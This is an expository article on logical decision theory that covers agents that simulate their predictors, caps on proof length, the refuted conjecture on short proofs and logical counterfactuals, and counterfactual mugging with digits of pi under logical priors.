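The lemma also holds for any statement built from these universal statements with "and", "or" and "not". Every true universal statement is an axiom of PA+Π1, and every false one has a counterexample that PA can check. Conversely, ZFC proves that PA+Π1 is sound. A claim about which action the side with ZFC takes is a statement of this kind, because the action depends on whether ZFC proves each of finitely many sentences, and "ZFC doesn't prove this" means that no number encodes a proof.

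The results are the same as before. An agent with ZFC trusts a predictor with PA+Π1 and one-boxes, while an agent with PA+Π1 simulates a predictor with ZFC and two-boxes. Neither side runs out of time in this version, but the agent that can work out everything the predictor does still ends up with $1,000, so the loss need not depend on the choice of N or on the predictor running out of time. Since no physical machine has a halting oracle, this version can't show how much extra computing power is enough to cause the loss, a question the finite versions come closer to addressing.

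### Whether the simulating agent is right to two-box

The commenter defends two-boxing on the grounds that the agent can't prove the predictor's axioms consistent. This argument has some force in the finite cases, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including false ones about what the agent will do, whereas the agent knows for certain that the box is empty.

The infinite version weakens this defence. If ZFC is consistent, then its consistency is a true universal statement about numbers, and so an axiom of PA+Π1. The simulating agent can therefore prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, yet it still two-boxes. It can't prove that the predictor's theorems about the agent's action are true. That requires more than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove some false statements.

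Assuring the agent that the predictor's theorems about its action are true would not help either. Suppose the agent's axioms are sound and imply that whatever the predictor proves about the agent's action is true, and the agent can still run the predictor. If the predictor had proved that the agent one-boxes, the agent would prove that the box is full and that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. It would then two-box, making the predictor's theorem false. If the predictor had proved that the agent two-boxes, the agent could prove A() = 2. "If A() = 1 then U() = 1,001,000" would follow, because its premise is false. The agent would find this on its first pass and one-box, again making the predictor's theorem false.

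A predictor that proves only truths therefore cannot prove anything about this agent's choice, so it leaves the box empty by default. The agent deduces this and two-boxes for $1,000. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 version noticed a similar difficulty. The commenter suggested that the predictor's extra axiom might be an unfair advantage, but pointed out that giving the agent an equivalent axiom about the predictor would make both proof systems inconsistent.

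The commenter who defended two-boxing was still worried that the agent can prove that one-boxing yields $0 but can't prove that it yields $1,000,000. If the agent could prove both, it could prove that it doesn't one-box, and Slepnev and Nesov's "chicken" step is designed to handle that case. If it could prove neither, it would at least have no definite estimate of what one-boxing is worth. But because it can prove only the first, the value of one-boxing seems to be settled at $0.

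This theorem also differs from the spurious ones that mislead an agent in the ordinary problem. The agent proves it by calculating the actual forecast and adding up what is in the boxes, and the proof doesn't depend on the assumption A() = 1 being false. Neither searching for the best payoff first nor playing chicken removes the theorem. It is correct about the box as it stands, but it doesn't reflect that the predictor would have filled the box for a program it could prove would one-box. Capping the agent's search could stop it from deducing the forecast, but the agent would still need axioms that let it trust the predictor to prove that one-boxing pays.

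## Limits on proof length and running time

Whether a capped agent has to trust the predictor depends on what the predictor looks for. A predictor that searches for proofs of either choice might, if its axioms are inconsistent, find a proof of two-boxing first and leave the large box empty for an agent that one-boxes. If the predictor instead looks only for a proof of one-boxing, and fills the large box if and only if it finds one, the agent only needs to make sure that the predictor can find such a proof. It can do this by stopping early, regardless of what it can prove about the predictor's axioms.

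### A cap set by the designer

A comment under *Predictable Exploration* works through such a case. The agent reasons in PA, while the predictor uses PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent, and has time T1 to look for its proof. The agent's computer would allow it a far longer time T2, but the agent stops after T0, which is much shorter than T1 and still long enough to find interesting proofs. It can then reason as follows:

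1. If it one-boxes, it will have done so within the time T0.
2. A record of such a short run is a proof of one-boxing, and the predictor has time to find it.
3. The predictor will therefore fill the large box, so one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

The agent finds no proof that two-boxing yields more, so it one-boxes. It may not be able to prove that two-boxing yields only $1,000, because PA doesn't rule out that the predictor reaches a false conclusion and fills the box for a two-boxer. This doesn't harm an agent that takes the action with the best proven payoff. Without the cap, the same agent would go on to prove what the forecast is and take both boxes.

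The cap must give the agent enough time to find this argument while keeping its run short enough for the predictor to reproduce. Exhaustive search makes the second condition hard to meet. If each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidate proofs by ten, searching all proofs of up to 60 symbols takes about 10^60 steps, far more than any real computer could perform. Even a predictor that could simulate 10^60 steps, but no more, could not reproduce the run of an agent that went on to search proofs of 61 symbols.

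A cap that suits one predictor can also hurt the agent on other problems. If someone offers the same agent a prize for factorising a large number, it should use all the time it has. The commenter saw no way to make the short search choose a policy that earns the million here but thinks for longer where that helps. Slepnev had met the same difficulty. He credited Nesov with suggesting that the agent decide quickly, using a small fraction of its resources, to give the predictor a chance of working out what it will do. Slepnev thought this might lead to a solution one day but didn't know how to formalise it in general.

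### An agent that reasons about its own running time

In 2012 Slepnev posed the limited predictor problem, a simpler problem in which to look for a general method, and gave Wei Dai much of the credit for the results. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps and predicts the choice it returns. If the program hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes that the agent will two-box. An agent that runs for much longer than N steps can work out that the predictor ran out of steps and that the large box is empty. It then takes both boxes for $1,000, as Drescher's agent does.

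A program with the single instruction "one-box" would get the million, but it would also one-box against Nesov's rock. Slepnev wanted a program that starts from the source code of whatever problem it faces and discovers in time that one-boxing pays. At first he expected to find one that would succeed for every N above some minimum.

His earlier agent with a halting oracle does succeed if the predictor can run the agent's program together with its calls to the oracle. The oracle does all the difficult computation instantly, so the agent's own running time has a provable upper bound. If N is above that bound, the agent learns from the oracle that the predictor will be correct, and one-boxes.

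Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs itself, and it fails for most values of N because most are algorithmically random, meaning that no program much shorter than N's digits can output N. Suppose N is such a number with 1,000 binary digits. The predictor's code must specify N, so it contains about 1,000 bits or more. Any proof about the world program must contain that program's code, including the predictor's, so the proof is at least as long. An exhaustive search has to go through about 2^1,000 shorter strings before reaching it. N is less than 2^1,000, so the predictor gives up before the agent finds its proof. A larger N doesn't help, because the proof gets longer along with N's description.

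A prover that built the right proof directly would avoid this obstacle, but its designer would need a method for finding such proofs quickly in unforeseen problems. Slepnev instead considered very large values of N with short definitions. One commenter suggested 3^^^3, a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes.

An agent that one-boxes but takes more than N steps finds an empty box, so the theorem used in the ordinary Newcomb problem, "if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000", no longer follows from the world's code alone. The code does imply that "if A() = 1 and A() finishes within N steps, then U() = 1,000,000", so Slepnev's agent includes its own running time in the premise. It searches for proofs in stages, allowing longer proofs at each stage, and a function g(L) gives an upper bound on its total running time if it stops at stage L. When it finds that an action combined with a running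 time below g(L) yields the best payoff, it takes the action and stops, which makes both parts of the premise true.

If the intended proof has length L, the agent succeeds for every N above g(L). To guard against spurious theorems, it also has to examine proofs up to some much greater length f(L). Slepnev's example is f(L) = 10^L. If searching all proofs of up to n symbols takes about 10^n steps, then g(L) is roughly 10^(10^L). The table assumes that the intended proof takes 5,000 symbols, not counting those that define N.

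| Definition of N in the predictor's code | Length of the intended proof | Agent's running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number, written out in 1,000,000 digits | 1,005,000 | 10^(10^1,005,000) | Predictor gives up |
| 10^(10^1000) | 5,012 | 10^(10^5,012) | Predictor gives up |
| 10^(10^(10^4)) | 5,014 | 10^(10^5,014) | Predictor sees the agent one-box |

In the last row, N equals 10^(10^10,000), which is far above the agent's running time. That running time is doubly exponential in the length of a proof that contains the definition of N, while a number written in ordinary digits is only exponential in the length of its definition. N must therefore grow faster than doubly exponentially in the length of its definition, which is why Slepnev's example needs triple exponentials or an even more compact notation. No physical predictor could run for N steps. The result shows that an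 agent can, in principle, find its own stopping point against a predictor that is "limited" only in being finite.

A commenter questioned whether the agent needs to mention its running time, since a proof about what it returns should contain the same information implicitly. Slepnev replied that the agent might never find a proof that leaves out the running time. The commenter then tried to derive one kind of theorem from the other, but conceded that an agent may easily prove a statement without having a short proof that it will do so.

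Slepnev's broader idea was that a program can control more about itself than its output. If payoffs depended on it, the program could choose how much memory to use or arrange to run for an even number of clock cycles. The agent he described handles problems in which payoffs depend only on the answer and the running time, and giving the same answer sooner never hurts. Drescher's problem doesn't quite fit this description, because its predictor reasons about the agent's program without running it, so the program's running time doesn't determine how easy it is to predict.

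### Keeping the forecast unproved

Nesov addressed Drescher's problem more directly, by looking for a way to keep the agent from deducing the forecast before it chooses. His diagonal method is named after a standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. If such a program existed, one could write another that runs it on its own source code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Similarly, if an agent would act contrary to anything a predictor proved about its action, a predictor that proves only truths can't prove anything about that action.

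In the "chicken" step, the agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. Without an oracle, it matters how long the proofs it checks can be. Let L be the length of the intended proofs, and suppose the agent could also find a spurious theorem of similar length, such as "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". Together with the intended theorem about one-boxing, this gives a proof that A() = 1 is false, only a little longer than 2L. The agent therefore checks all proofs up to that length. If its axioms are sound, it never finds a proof that rules out an action, so the short spurious theorem can't exist. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that the length of the check is part of the agent's program, so increasing it may make the intended proofs longer too. Nesov agreed that the method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the designer has lengthened the check.

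For Drescher's problem, Nesov assumes a predictor that looks only for a proof that the agent one-boxes. If its axioms are sound, it forecasts one-boxing only for agents that do one-box. The agent first reasons for M steps, and two-boxes if it proves in that time that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. Finding such a proof would make the forecast false, so the agent can't find one. It may still be able to prove "if I one-box, the predictor forecasts one-boxing", which it needs to see that one-boxing pays. Nesov hoped that an agent that decides at this point would be simple enough for the predictor to analyze. His post left open the problem of proving that the predictor would forecast one-boxing and the agent would one-box.

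Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply forecast two-boxing. Dai explained why it might. If the predictor outputs "one-box", a record of its run is a proof of that output, with length proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that checks all proofs up to that length must find it, so Nesov's rule could prevent the agent from finding the proof only by preventing the favourable forecast. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, and that the agent decides before it has taken enough steps to simulate the predictor.

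This answers Dai's objection but makes the cap necessary again. The agent would two-box if it learned of a favourable forecast, and this same disposition costs Drescher's agent the million. The disposition is harmless here only if the agent chooses before it can learn the forecast by simulation, so someone still has to set M with the predictor's running time in mind.

Dai also asked how the agent can tell which parts of the world are opponents whose behaviour it should avoid predicting, and called this a potentially "show-stopping problem". Nesov replied that the post collected uses of one trick and didn't offer a complete algorithm. Nesov suggested that the agent should perhaps treat all sorts of facts this way, leaving each one unpredictable on its own but predictable given an assumption about the agent's choice, and that this might even be what it means to gain control over a fact.

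Some facts are not worth controlling by this method, though. A commenter under *Predictable Exploration* describes acting contrary to predictions as a way to cut logical links between an agent and its predictor. In matching pennies, where one player wins by guessing the other's choice, the other player should want to cut such a link. But the chicken step cuts every link it can, including the short abstract reasoning that would let a partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma foresee cooperation. An agent in Drescher's problem depends on this kind of link.

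### Whether short proofs are the right ones to act on

An agent that stops early acts on short proofs and never finds the long ones. This would be easier to defend if short proofs were a better guide to an action's consequences than long ones, as they seem to be in Drescher's problem. There, a short argument from the predictor's reliability leads to "if I one-box, the box is full", while the agent needs a long simulation to reach "if I one-box, I get nothing".

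Scott Garrabrant proposed a general principle of this sort at a workshop on decision theory. Suppose the shortest proof of "if φ then ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if φ then not ψ". Garrabrant conjectured that ψ is then what really would be the case if φ were true, even if φ is false. Most participants thought this must be wrong, but they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture" after trying and failing to find a counterexample. Garrabrant deliberately didn't define "much shorter" precisely, and "what really would be the case" had no formal definition.

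*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes it with a small world and a simple agent:

```
U() = 10 if A() = 1 and PA is consistent
       0 if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent
       5 if A() = 2

A() = 1 if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", otherwise 2
```

PA is consistent, so action 1 would presumably pay 10. But PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0", by roughly the following argument:

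1. If A() = 1, the agent's search succeeded, so PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
2. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
3. U() is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U() = 0.

The agent therefore never finds the proof it is looking for, and takes action 2 for a payoff of 5. The argument is logically valid, but it goes from the action back to a conclusion about the proof search that would have caused it. Someone asking what action 1 would lead to wants to hold the causes of the action fixed.

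The counterexample still works if the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The length of the backward argument then grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can also prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 10", by running the agent and finding that the premise is false, but any such proof must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1. So the short proof gives the wrong payoff and the long one gives the right payoff, which is the reverse of what the conjecture predicts.

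*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revised the idea by adding "PA is consistent" to the premises. Together with A() = 1, this contradicts what PA can prove, so every statement has a proof, and only the lengths of the proofs can distinguish the statements. U() = 10 has a short proof that only requires reading the world's code, while the proof of U() = 0 is longer because it uses Gödel's theorem. Comparing lengths gives the right answer here, but another counterexample also refuted the revised conjecture. The conjecture was meant for outside observers and did not address how an agent should evaluate its own actions. *Counterfactual Induction* later developed a variant of logical induction based on proof lengths to give well-defined answers about impossible worlds.

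A true version of the conjecture wouldn't have solved Drescher's problem by itself. As a commenter on the original version noted, the agent would need a short proof that if it takes an action, the predictor forecasts that action. The agent has such a proof only if it reasons in a way the predictor can follow.

### When the agent has to simulate

All these proposals assume that the agent can choose without simulating the predictor. Alex Mennen's algorithm for Drescher's problem commits to an action early in its reasoning. It estimates what each action would yield using a component that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The predictor can simulate the agent until it commits, then prove that the agent will one-box whatever it computes afterwards.

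One reader doubted that the algorithm always one-boxes, even if it assigns a high probability to the predictor's axioms being consistent. The algorithm might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that those axioms are inconsistent. An inconsistent predictor could prove that the agent one-boxes, so two-boxing would appear to yield a full box and a total of $1,001,000. The same kind of backward inference undermines the conjecture about short proofs. Mennen had already mentioned this possibility but had no proof that the algorithm avoids it.

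A commenter then put two harder cases to Mennen. In the first, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a complete simulation of the predictor before it says "one box" or "two boxes". Mennen suggested that the agent could commit to one-boxing before finishing the simulation. The commenter objected that this agent's action is its whole output, a simulation followed by a choice. The agent can't prove that any such output pays more than zero without proving that the simulation in it is correct, so it seems unable to commit before simulating.

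Mennen accepted that the algorithm would have to be modified to look for ways to divide its output into pieces and choose the pieces separately, early enough for the predictor to follow. It would also need a rule for deciding which divisions to consider and how much computing power to use on each. The agent also can't expect any payoff unless it trusts itself to produce a correct simulation later, so Mennen proposed handing the simulation to a subroutine that is easier to reason about than the agent as a whole. These problems didn't trouble Mennen much, because the algorithm was meant to be a minimal solution that behaves correctly for good reasons, not a fully general one.

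In the second case, someone has encrypted the description of the problem, and the key is the simulation of the predictor. Until the agent runs that simulation, it knows only that decrypting the description will reveal the rules. It can't usefully commit to one-boxing early, because it doesn't yet know there are boxes to choose between. By the time it learns that one-boxing could pay, it already knows what the predictor forecast.

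Mennen first thought that the agent could use the simulation to read the rules but not to model the predictor. If the predictor could verify or assume that the agent simulates it correctly, it could skip the agent's simulation and consider only what the agent does with the decrypted problem. The commenter asked what principle would tell an updateless agent to set aside conclusions it had already reached, and Mennen had no good answer.

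This case is a serious difficulty for any remedy that works by limiting computation. An agent that refuses to simulate never learns what it would gain by refusing, and it may lose a prize in a different problem that the same key would have unlocked. An agent that simulates can earn the million only by ignoring part of what it knows. The case doesn't count against caps in problems where the agent learns the rules first, but it shows that a theory based only on stopping early would be incomplete.

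### Early enough and late enough

In the ordinary version of Drescher's problem, the agent knows the rules from the start, so it could in principle choose when to stop thinking. According to the comment under *Predictable Exploration*, the agent would have to prove two things to conclude that it should stop now. If it stops now and one-boxes, the predictor will be able to prove this, and the agent will get the million. If it keeps thinking, the predictor won't be able to prove what it does, and the agent will get only the small prize.

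The agent must reach this conclusion early enough to prove that the predictor could still follow its run, but late enough to have checked that the predictor reaches no false results in the time it has. The second condition didn't apply when the designer set the cap, because the agent then only compared the payoffs it could prove. An agent deciding whether to continue needs to know the highest payoff that continuing could bring. Unless it can rule out a false proof that it one-boxes, it can't rule out getting $1,001,000 by thinking longer and taking both boxes, because the predictor might still fill the box.

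The agent could check the predictor by running it to the end, but this takes about as long as the predictor's whole search, which is too late. To finish sooner, the agent would need a short general argument that the predictor proves nothing false, and Löb's theorem makes such arguments hard to find. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Roughly, if a system can prove that a claim is true whenever the claim has a proof within a certain length, and that length is large enough, then the system can prove the claim.

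If PA had such an assurance for every claim, it could prove every claim, including false ones. So the agent can't assure itself with little computation that a predictor avoids errors within such a limit, even if the predictor shares the agent's axioms, and the predictor in this example has stronger ones. The commenter concluded that a proof length satisfying both conditions is very unlikely to exist. This is a judgement about what bounded versions of Löb's theorem imply, and the comment doesn't prove that the window is always empty. The commenter thought that a logical inductor would quite probably have a similar window, because it can come to trust a stronger logic without proving it sound.

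An agent that chooses its own cap therefore needs a way to estimate what further thought would gain or lose before doing it. The estimate has to include the effect on anyone trying to predict the agent, and it has to bound the payoff from continuing without a proof that the predictor is sound. In the encrypted version, the agent also needs a reason to keep to an earlier valuation of its actions after a later deduction contradicts it.

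The agent might acquire such estimates by practice. In the exchange with Kosoy, Demski imagined a system that receives the source code of a whole problem, including the code of the predictor and of the system itself. It spends the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems chosen at random, and tries to maximise its score on each one separately. In time it could notice a class of problems in which deciding early raises its score, and apply this to the problem it was given. But practice uses up thinking time, and nothing guarantees that the agent will learn this while the predictor can still follow its reasoning.

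The agent can't win against every predictor, however it chooses its cap. Slepnev agreed that N has a lower limit when a commenter pointed out that an agent needs time to read the problem and recognise its options. If the predictor gives up after three steps, it will predict two-boxing for every agent that needs four steps to find out what the boxes contain.

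## Logical updatelessness and bets on a digit of pi

In the encrypted version of Drescher's problem, the agent learns the rules too late to refuse to simulate the predictor. It can still get the million if it evaluates its policies using the probabilities it had before the simulation. An agent is logically updateless if it treats all its calculations and observations this way.

A logically updateless agent needs a logical prior, a fixed assignment of probabilities to logical facts that it or its designer had not yet worked out. It picks the policy with the highest expected payoff under this prior and follows that policy whatever it later proves. Unlike an agent that declines to compute, it may derive any fact, because it ignores the result when it ranks policies.

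### A mugging without a coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov 2009) replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The predictor correctly announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8. Because 8 is even, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, it would have paid the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 for an even digit.

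An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to favour either parity. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives each possible value of the 10^100th digit a probability of about 1/10, although it was an open problem whether pi's digits are evenly distributed. Before the calculation, the policy of paying is therefore worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

After the calculation, an agent that pays loses $100 and gets nothing in return.

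Now suppose someone offers a plain bet with the same stakes. The agent wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and the agent may turn the bet down. The table gives the value of two policies before the agent knows the digit.

| Policy | Plain bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet, or pay when asked, without using the digit | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Calculate the digit, and refuse if it is even | $5,000 | $0 |

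In the plain bet, calculating first is worth $50, because the agent avoids a $100 loss half the time. In the mugging, the same policy gives up the whole $4,950, because the predictor rewards only agents that would pay when the digit is even.

A flat refusal to compute the digit would cost the agent $50 in the plain bet. In the mugging, refusing wouldn't keep the agent ignorant, because the predictor asks for money only when the digit is even. An agent that trusts the predictor learns the parity from the request, and if it updates on that, it keeps its $100. A UDT1.1 agent wouldn't update on the request, but it would still have to avoid computing the digit while it compared policies.

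The mugging also requires more of an agent than Drescher's problem does. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes updateless policies that have only an upside from those whose upside is mixed. An agent that predictably one-boxes gets a million dollars, whereas one that pays the mugger loses $100, and the gain would go to a version of it in a world where pi has a different digit. A commenter added that an agent in Drescher's problem can make its own situation impossible by choosing differently, while the mugged agent exists whatever it does. Someone could consistently accept one-boxing in Drescher's problem and refuse to pay the mugger.

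### A weak programmer and a strong agent

In March 2012 Wei Dai posed a bargaining problem with a similar structure. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. The millionth digit of pi is odd, so the predictor has given the paperclip agent a universe that could hold 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the staple agent would have received a universe that could hold 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before calculating the digit, both agents would have agreed to give each other any universe they received, since this turns each agent's 50% chance of 10^10 of the objects it wants into a 50% chance of 10^20. Once the paperclip agent has checked the digit, keeping the agreement leaves it with no paperclips.

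One participant first thought that the paperclip agent should keep everything, because both agents can know the digit and the loser has nothing to offer. Another asked what the agent should do if it could rewrite itself before it could calculate the digit. The first participant changed sides more than once and ended up unsure how to make such decisions.

Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, restated the problem as a mugging and gave an argument for paying:

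1. An agent that can't calculate the digit has to write a program P that can. P will face the mugging, and the agent that wrote it will receive the winnings.
2. All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked, so the agent only has to choose between "pay" and "refuse".
3. Choosing "pay" is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An agent that gives each parity a probability of one half accepts this bet.

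The weak agent therefore writes a program that pays, even though the program can compute that the digit is even as easily as that 2 + 2 = 4. If the weak agent, following its own theory, would refuse to pay once it had P's computing power, then it would not want P to follow that theory, and so it is not reflectively stable. Slepnev found the conclusion startling, because P must keep caring about worlds that it knows are logically impossible.

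Someone who discussed the argument with Slepnev rejected the second step. The weak agent can't calculate the digit, but it can refer to it, so it could write P to act one way if the digit is even and another if it is odd. This is clearly the right program for the plain bet, but it helps in the mugging only if P can tell a real request from one the predictor is imagining.

A commenter on the 2012 post gave a principled reason for treating the digit differently from a coin. UDT evaluates policies over a fixed collection of possible worlds. When an agent sees a coin land heads, it learns where it is in the collection, which still includes the worlds where the coin landed tails. If it calculates a digit, it learns something about the collection itself, and this can change the value of every policy. The commenter didn't know how the agent should weigh its earlier valuations against its later ones,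 but leaned towards not paying.

This objection doesn't show that the weak agent should write a different program, since it values P by the probabilities it has when it writes P. According to another comment in the thread, a logical prior is very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but Dai was asking the harder question of which theory an agent should follow. Slepnev's argument answers the second question only for someone who already thinks that an agent should do what it would earlier have wanted to commit to. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, agrees that updatelessness is what an agent needs if it only wants to maximise expected value under a fixed prior, but thinks there are other reasons against it.

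### Probabilities for impossible theories

In September 2013 Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worked on decision theory. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the results, most of which he credited to himself and the researcher Paul Christiano. He concluded that a single agent should pay in the mugging but calculate the digit when offered a plain bet. He wrote that the right theory should "refuse to calculate certain things" and rely on a logical prior inherited from creators who couldn't calculate them. But the algorithm he arrived at can calculate anything it finds useful.

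Ordinary probability theory can't supply the prior, because it assumes logical omniscience. As *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* explains, being uncertain about logical consequences means giving some probability to inconsistent possibilities. If the billionth digit of pi is even, then PA plus "the billionth digit is odd" is inconsistent, but the prior has to give it a probability of about half.

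The first attempt at the workshop built theories by adding axioms at random, checking only that the theory so far had no short proof of a contradiction. This process can get stuck, because a theory may have short refutations of both a statement and its negation. The second attempt scored each theory by how many consistency checks it passed, and defined A as implying B if the best-scoring theory that contained A also contained B. By this definition, PA implies both that it is consistent and that it is inconsistent, since adding either statement to PA produces no contradiction.

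The third attempt sampled proofs at random, favoring shorter ones. Let B be a program that the agent A might run, and let U() be the payoff. The agent picks a random theory from the prior, then a random valid proof in that theory of a statement of the form "if A runs B, then U() = something". The probability of a payoff u given B is the chance that the proved statement ends in "U() = u". Even an inconsistent theory produces usable probabilities this way, because its absurd conclusions tend to need longer proofs.

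An agent that used these probabilities to choose its answer directly would accept the plain bet for an expected $4,950 without checking the digit. The workshop algorithm therefore chooses which program to run next, an idea from Dai's proposed UDT2. One option is "calculate the digit, then accept if it is odd". PA plus "the digit is even" has a short proof that this program refuses the bet, and PA plus "the digit is odd" has a short proof that it accepts and wins. The program's expected value under the prior is $5,000, so the agent runs it. In the mugging, "pay when asked" has the highest expected value, so the agent runs that program.

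Slepnev called the algorithm UDT1.5 to avoid using up a major version number on something that might be wrong. Its choice depends heavily on having a suitable prior. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (Demski, 2016) proposed a different prior, designed so that an agent would endorse its own improvements in logical knowledge. Later work on policy selection takes the prior from an early stage of a logical inductor. An agent that hands control to a program must also be able to trust it, which is harder when the program is more powerful than the agent.

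### What the agent would have done

Suppose the digit is odd. To decide whether to pay out $10,000, the predictor has to know what the agent would have done if the digit had been even and the agent had checked it. But an agent that correctly checks an odd digit finds that it is odd. A commenter on the 2012 post, jacobt, argued that the predictor's question therefore has no answer, and the mugging isn't well defined. If the agent doesn't check, the predictor can tell it that the digit is even and see what it does.

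The coin version avoids this problem, because the agent's program can receive "heads" or "tails" as input, whichever way the coin landed. The digit version involves a counterfactual whose premise is logically impossible, which Soares and Fallenstein call a counterpossible.

Nesov suggested in a 2009 post that the predictor could edit the agent's program. Suppose the program contains the instruction "if the 10,001st digit is odd, give $100". That digit is 5, so the unedited program would give the money. To find out what the program would do if the digit were even, the predictor replaces the test "is the digit odd?" with "false" and runs the edited program. The edited program does not give the $100, so the predictor withholds the prize.

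Dai pointed out in reply to Nesov that an agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the predictor has edited the agent's program. The agent should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit. On this reading, it has an ordinary reason to be uncertain and doesn't have to care about impossible mathematics, because it may be the edited program running inside the predictor.

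Slepnev's definition uses proof lengths and doesn't require anyone to find the right line to edit. Suppose the trillionth digit is odd. The predictor adds to PA the false axiom that the digit is even. If this theory has a short proof that the agent pays, much shorter than PA's proof that the digit is odd, then the agent would have paid if the digit had been even.

At most one action can pass this test. If there were short proofs both that the agent pays and that it refuses, together they would refute the false axiom, so PA would have a short proof that the digit is odd, which we assumed it does not. With the false axiom, the theory also has short proofs that every correct calculator, inside or outside the agent, reports "even". Slepnev called the definition approximate and said that it fails in edge cases. The definition also resembles Garrabrant's conjecture about short proofs, which later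 turned out to have counterexamples, so it is probably not right in general.

A commenter in 2018 proposed a version of the mugging that doesn't need impossible worlds. At first, nobody can calculate anything about the parity of a certain digit of pi. The predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd, and p is then fixed. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent may pay $1 or refuse.

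An agent that will predictably pay expects 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50, and one that will predictably refuse expects $0. The predictor makes its estimate before it knows whether the digit is even or odd, so it never has to imagine a false theorem. This answers jacobt's objection when the predictor acts before it knows the digit, but not for Nesov's original predictor, which knows the digit before it evaluates the agent.

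### Recognising an imaginary request

An agent with a reliable calculator may do better than it would by paying every time. A commenter on the workshop notes suggested that it should pay only when the calculator's result differs from what the predictor tells it. If the digit is even, the predictor says so, the calculator shows "even", and the agent keeps its $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor imagines telling the agent that it is even. The imagined calculator still shows "odd", so the imagined agent pays, and the real agent receives $10,000. Before the digit is known, this policy has an expected value of $5,000, which is $50 more than always paying.

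The policy works only if the predictor leaves the calculator unchanged when it imagines a different digit. If the predictor also changes the calculator, the agent never sees a contradiction and never pays, so the policy is worth nothing. Slepnev's method assumes that the calculator changes.

A 2018 write-up of a discussion with Abram Demski showed that a universal inductor would behave much like the agent with the calculator. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that starts without being shown any theorems and whose beliefs form a proper probability distribution at every stage. If it runs for long enough and then receives enough of the early digits of a constant like pi, it gives a high probability to the correct value of a much later digit. It is therefore not an ideal logical prior, though it might seem like one because it has learned no mathematics.

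In the 2018 example, the predictor pays $2 if a distant binary digit has one value, provided the agent would pay $1 if it had the other. If the digit has the value that earns $2, the inductor adopts the policy of paying, which will almost certainly cost it nothing. If the digit has the value that costs $1, the inductor refuses. A commenter on the post objected that a sufficiently distant digit would be too hard for the inductor to predict, and that the mugging was meant for questions the agent can't answer in advance. The example therefore shows that conditioning a universal inductor on early digits doesn't make it updateless about facts it can work out. An agent facing a hard enough digit would still need to decide whether to pay.

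The predictor can't easily deceive an inductor that knows the digit. A logical inductor lets many simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical statements. Some traders calculate pi by standard methods, some by methods nobody has discovered, and others in encrypted form or by random sampling. To make the whole inductor believe a false digit, the predictor would have to change other facts connected with that digit, then facts connected with those, and eventually all of mathematics.

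Suppose the predictor instead changes only the calculations of pi that it can recognise. It asks two inductors to imagine the digit that would cost them $1. One relies on obscure methods, so it still believes the true digit, realises that the request is imaginary, and pays. The other relies on methods the predictor recognises, so it believes the false digit and refuses. The predictor then rewards only the first. The problem is unfair by the usual test, because the difference lies in how the inductors calculate pi.

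Participants in a 2025 exchange ran into the same difficulty. One thought an agent should obviously pay if the predictor edits the agent's knowledge of the digit and everything that follows from that knowledge. Another asked for an algorithm that could make this edit in an arbitrary mind, and suggested trying it on a simple one such as GPT-2, an early language model. This person suspected that no simple or unique method exists, in which case the right choice would depend on exactly how the predictor works, and might involve the agent tricking the predictor or rewriting itself into something the predictor can handle.

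The first participant admitted having no formal method. A third argued that the problem probably can't be formalised, because PA plus a false statement about pi proves everything. The first replied that an agent using something like logical induction might not run long enough to find the contradictions. That would make the problem usable for some agents, but it wouldn't give a general rule for editing a mind.

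### Where the prior should stop

A commenter on Nesov's 2009 post asked whether the agent should still pay if the predictor replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, then with the smallest non-negative integer, and finally with 0. Few people would pay $100 because of what the predictor would have done if 0 were odd. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay in the case of the digit but not in the case of 0 has to explain how the two cases differ.

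The value of paying gives a rough answer. If the prior gives the favourable parity a probability p, then paying is worthwhile when

p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100 > 0,

which requires p to be above about 1%. A prior that is certain that 0 is even makes the agent refuse. But the threshold falls as the prize grows. For a prize of $1 billion, one chance in ten million that 0 is odd is enough to make the agent pay, so the prior has to be extremely confident about easy facts.

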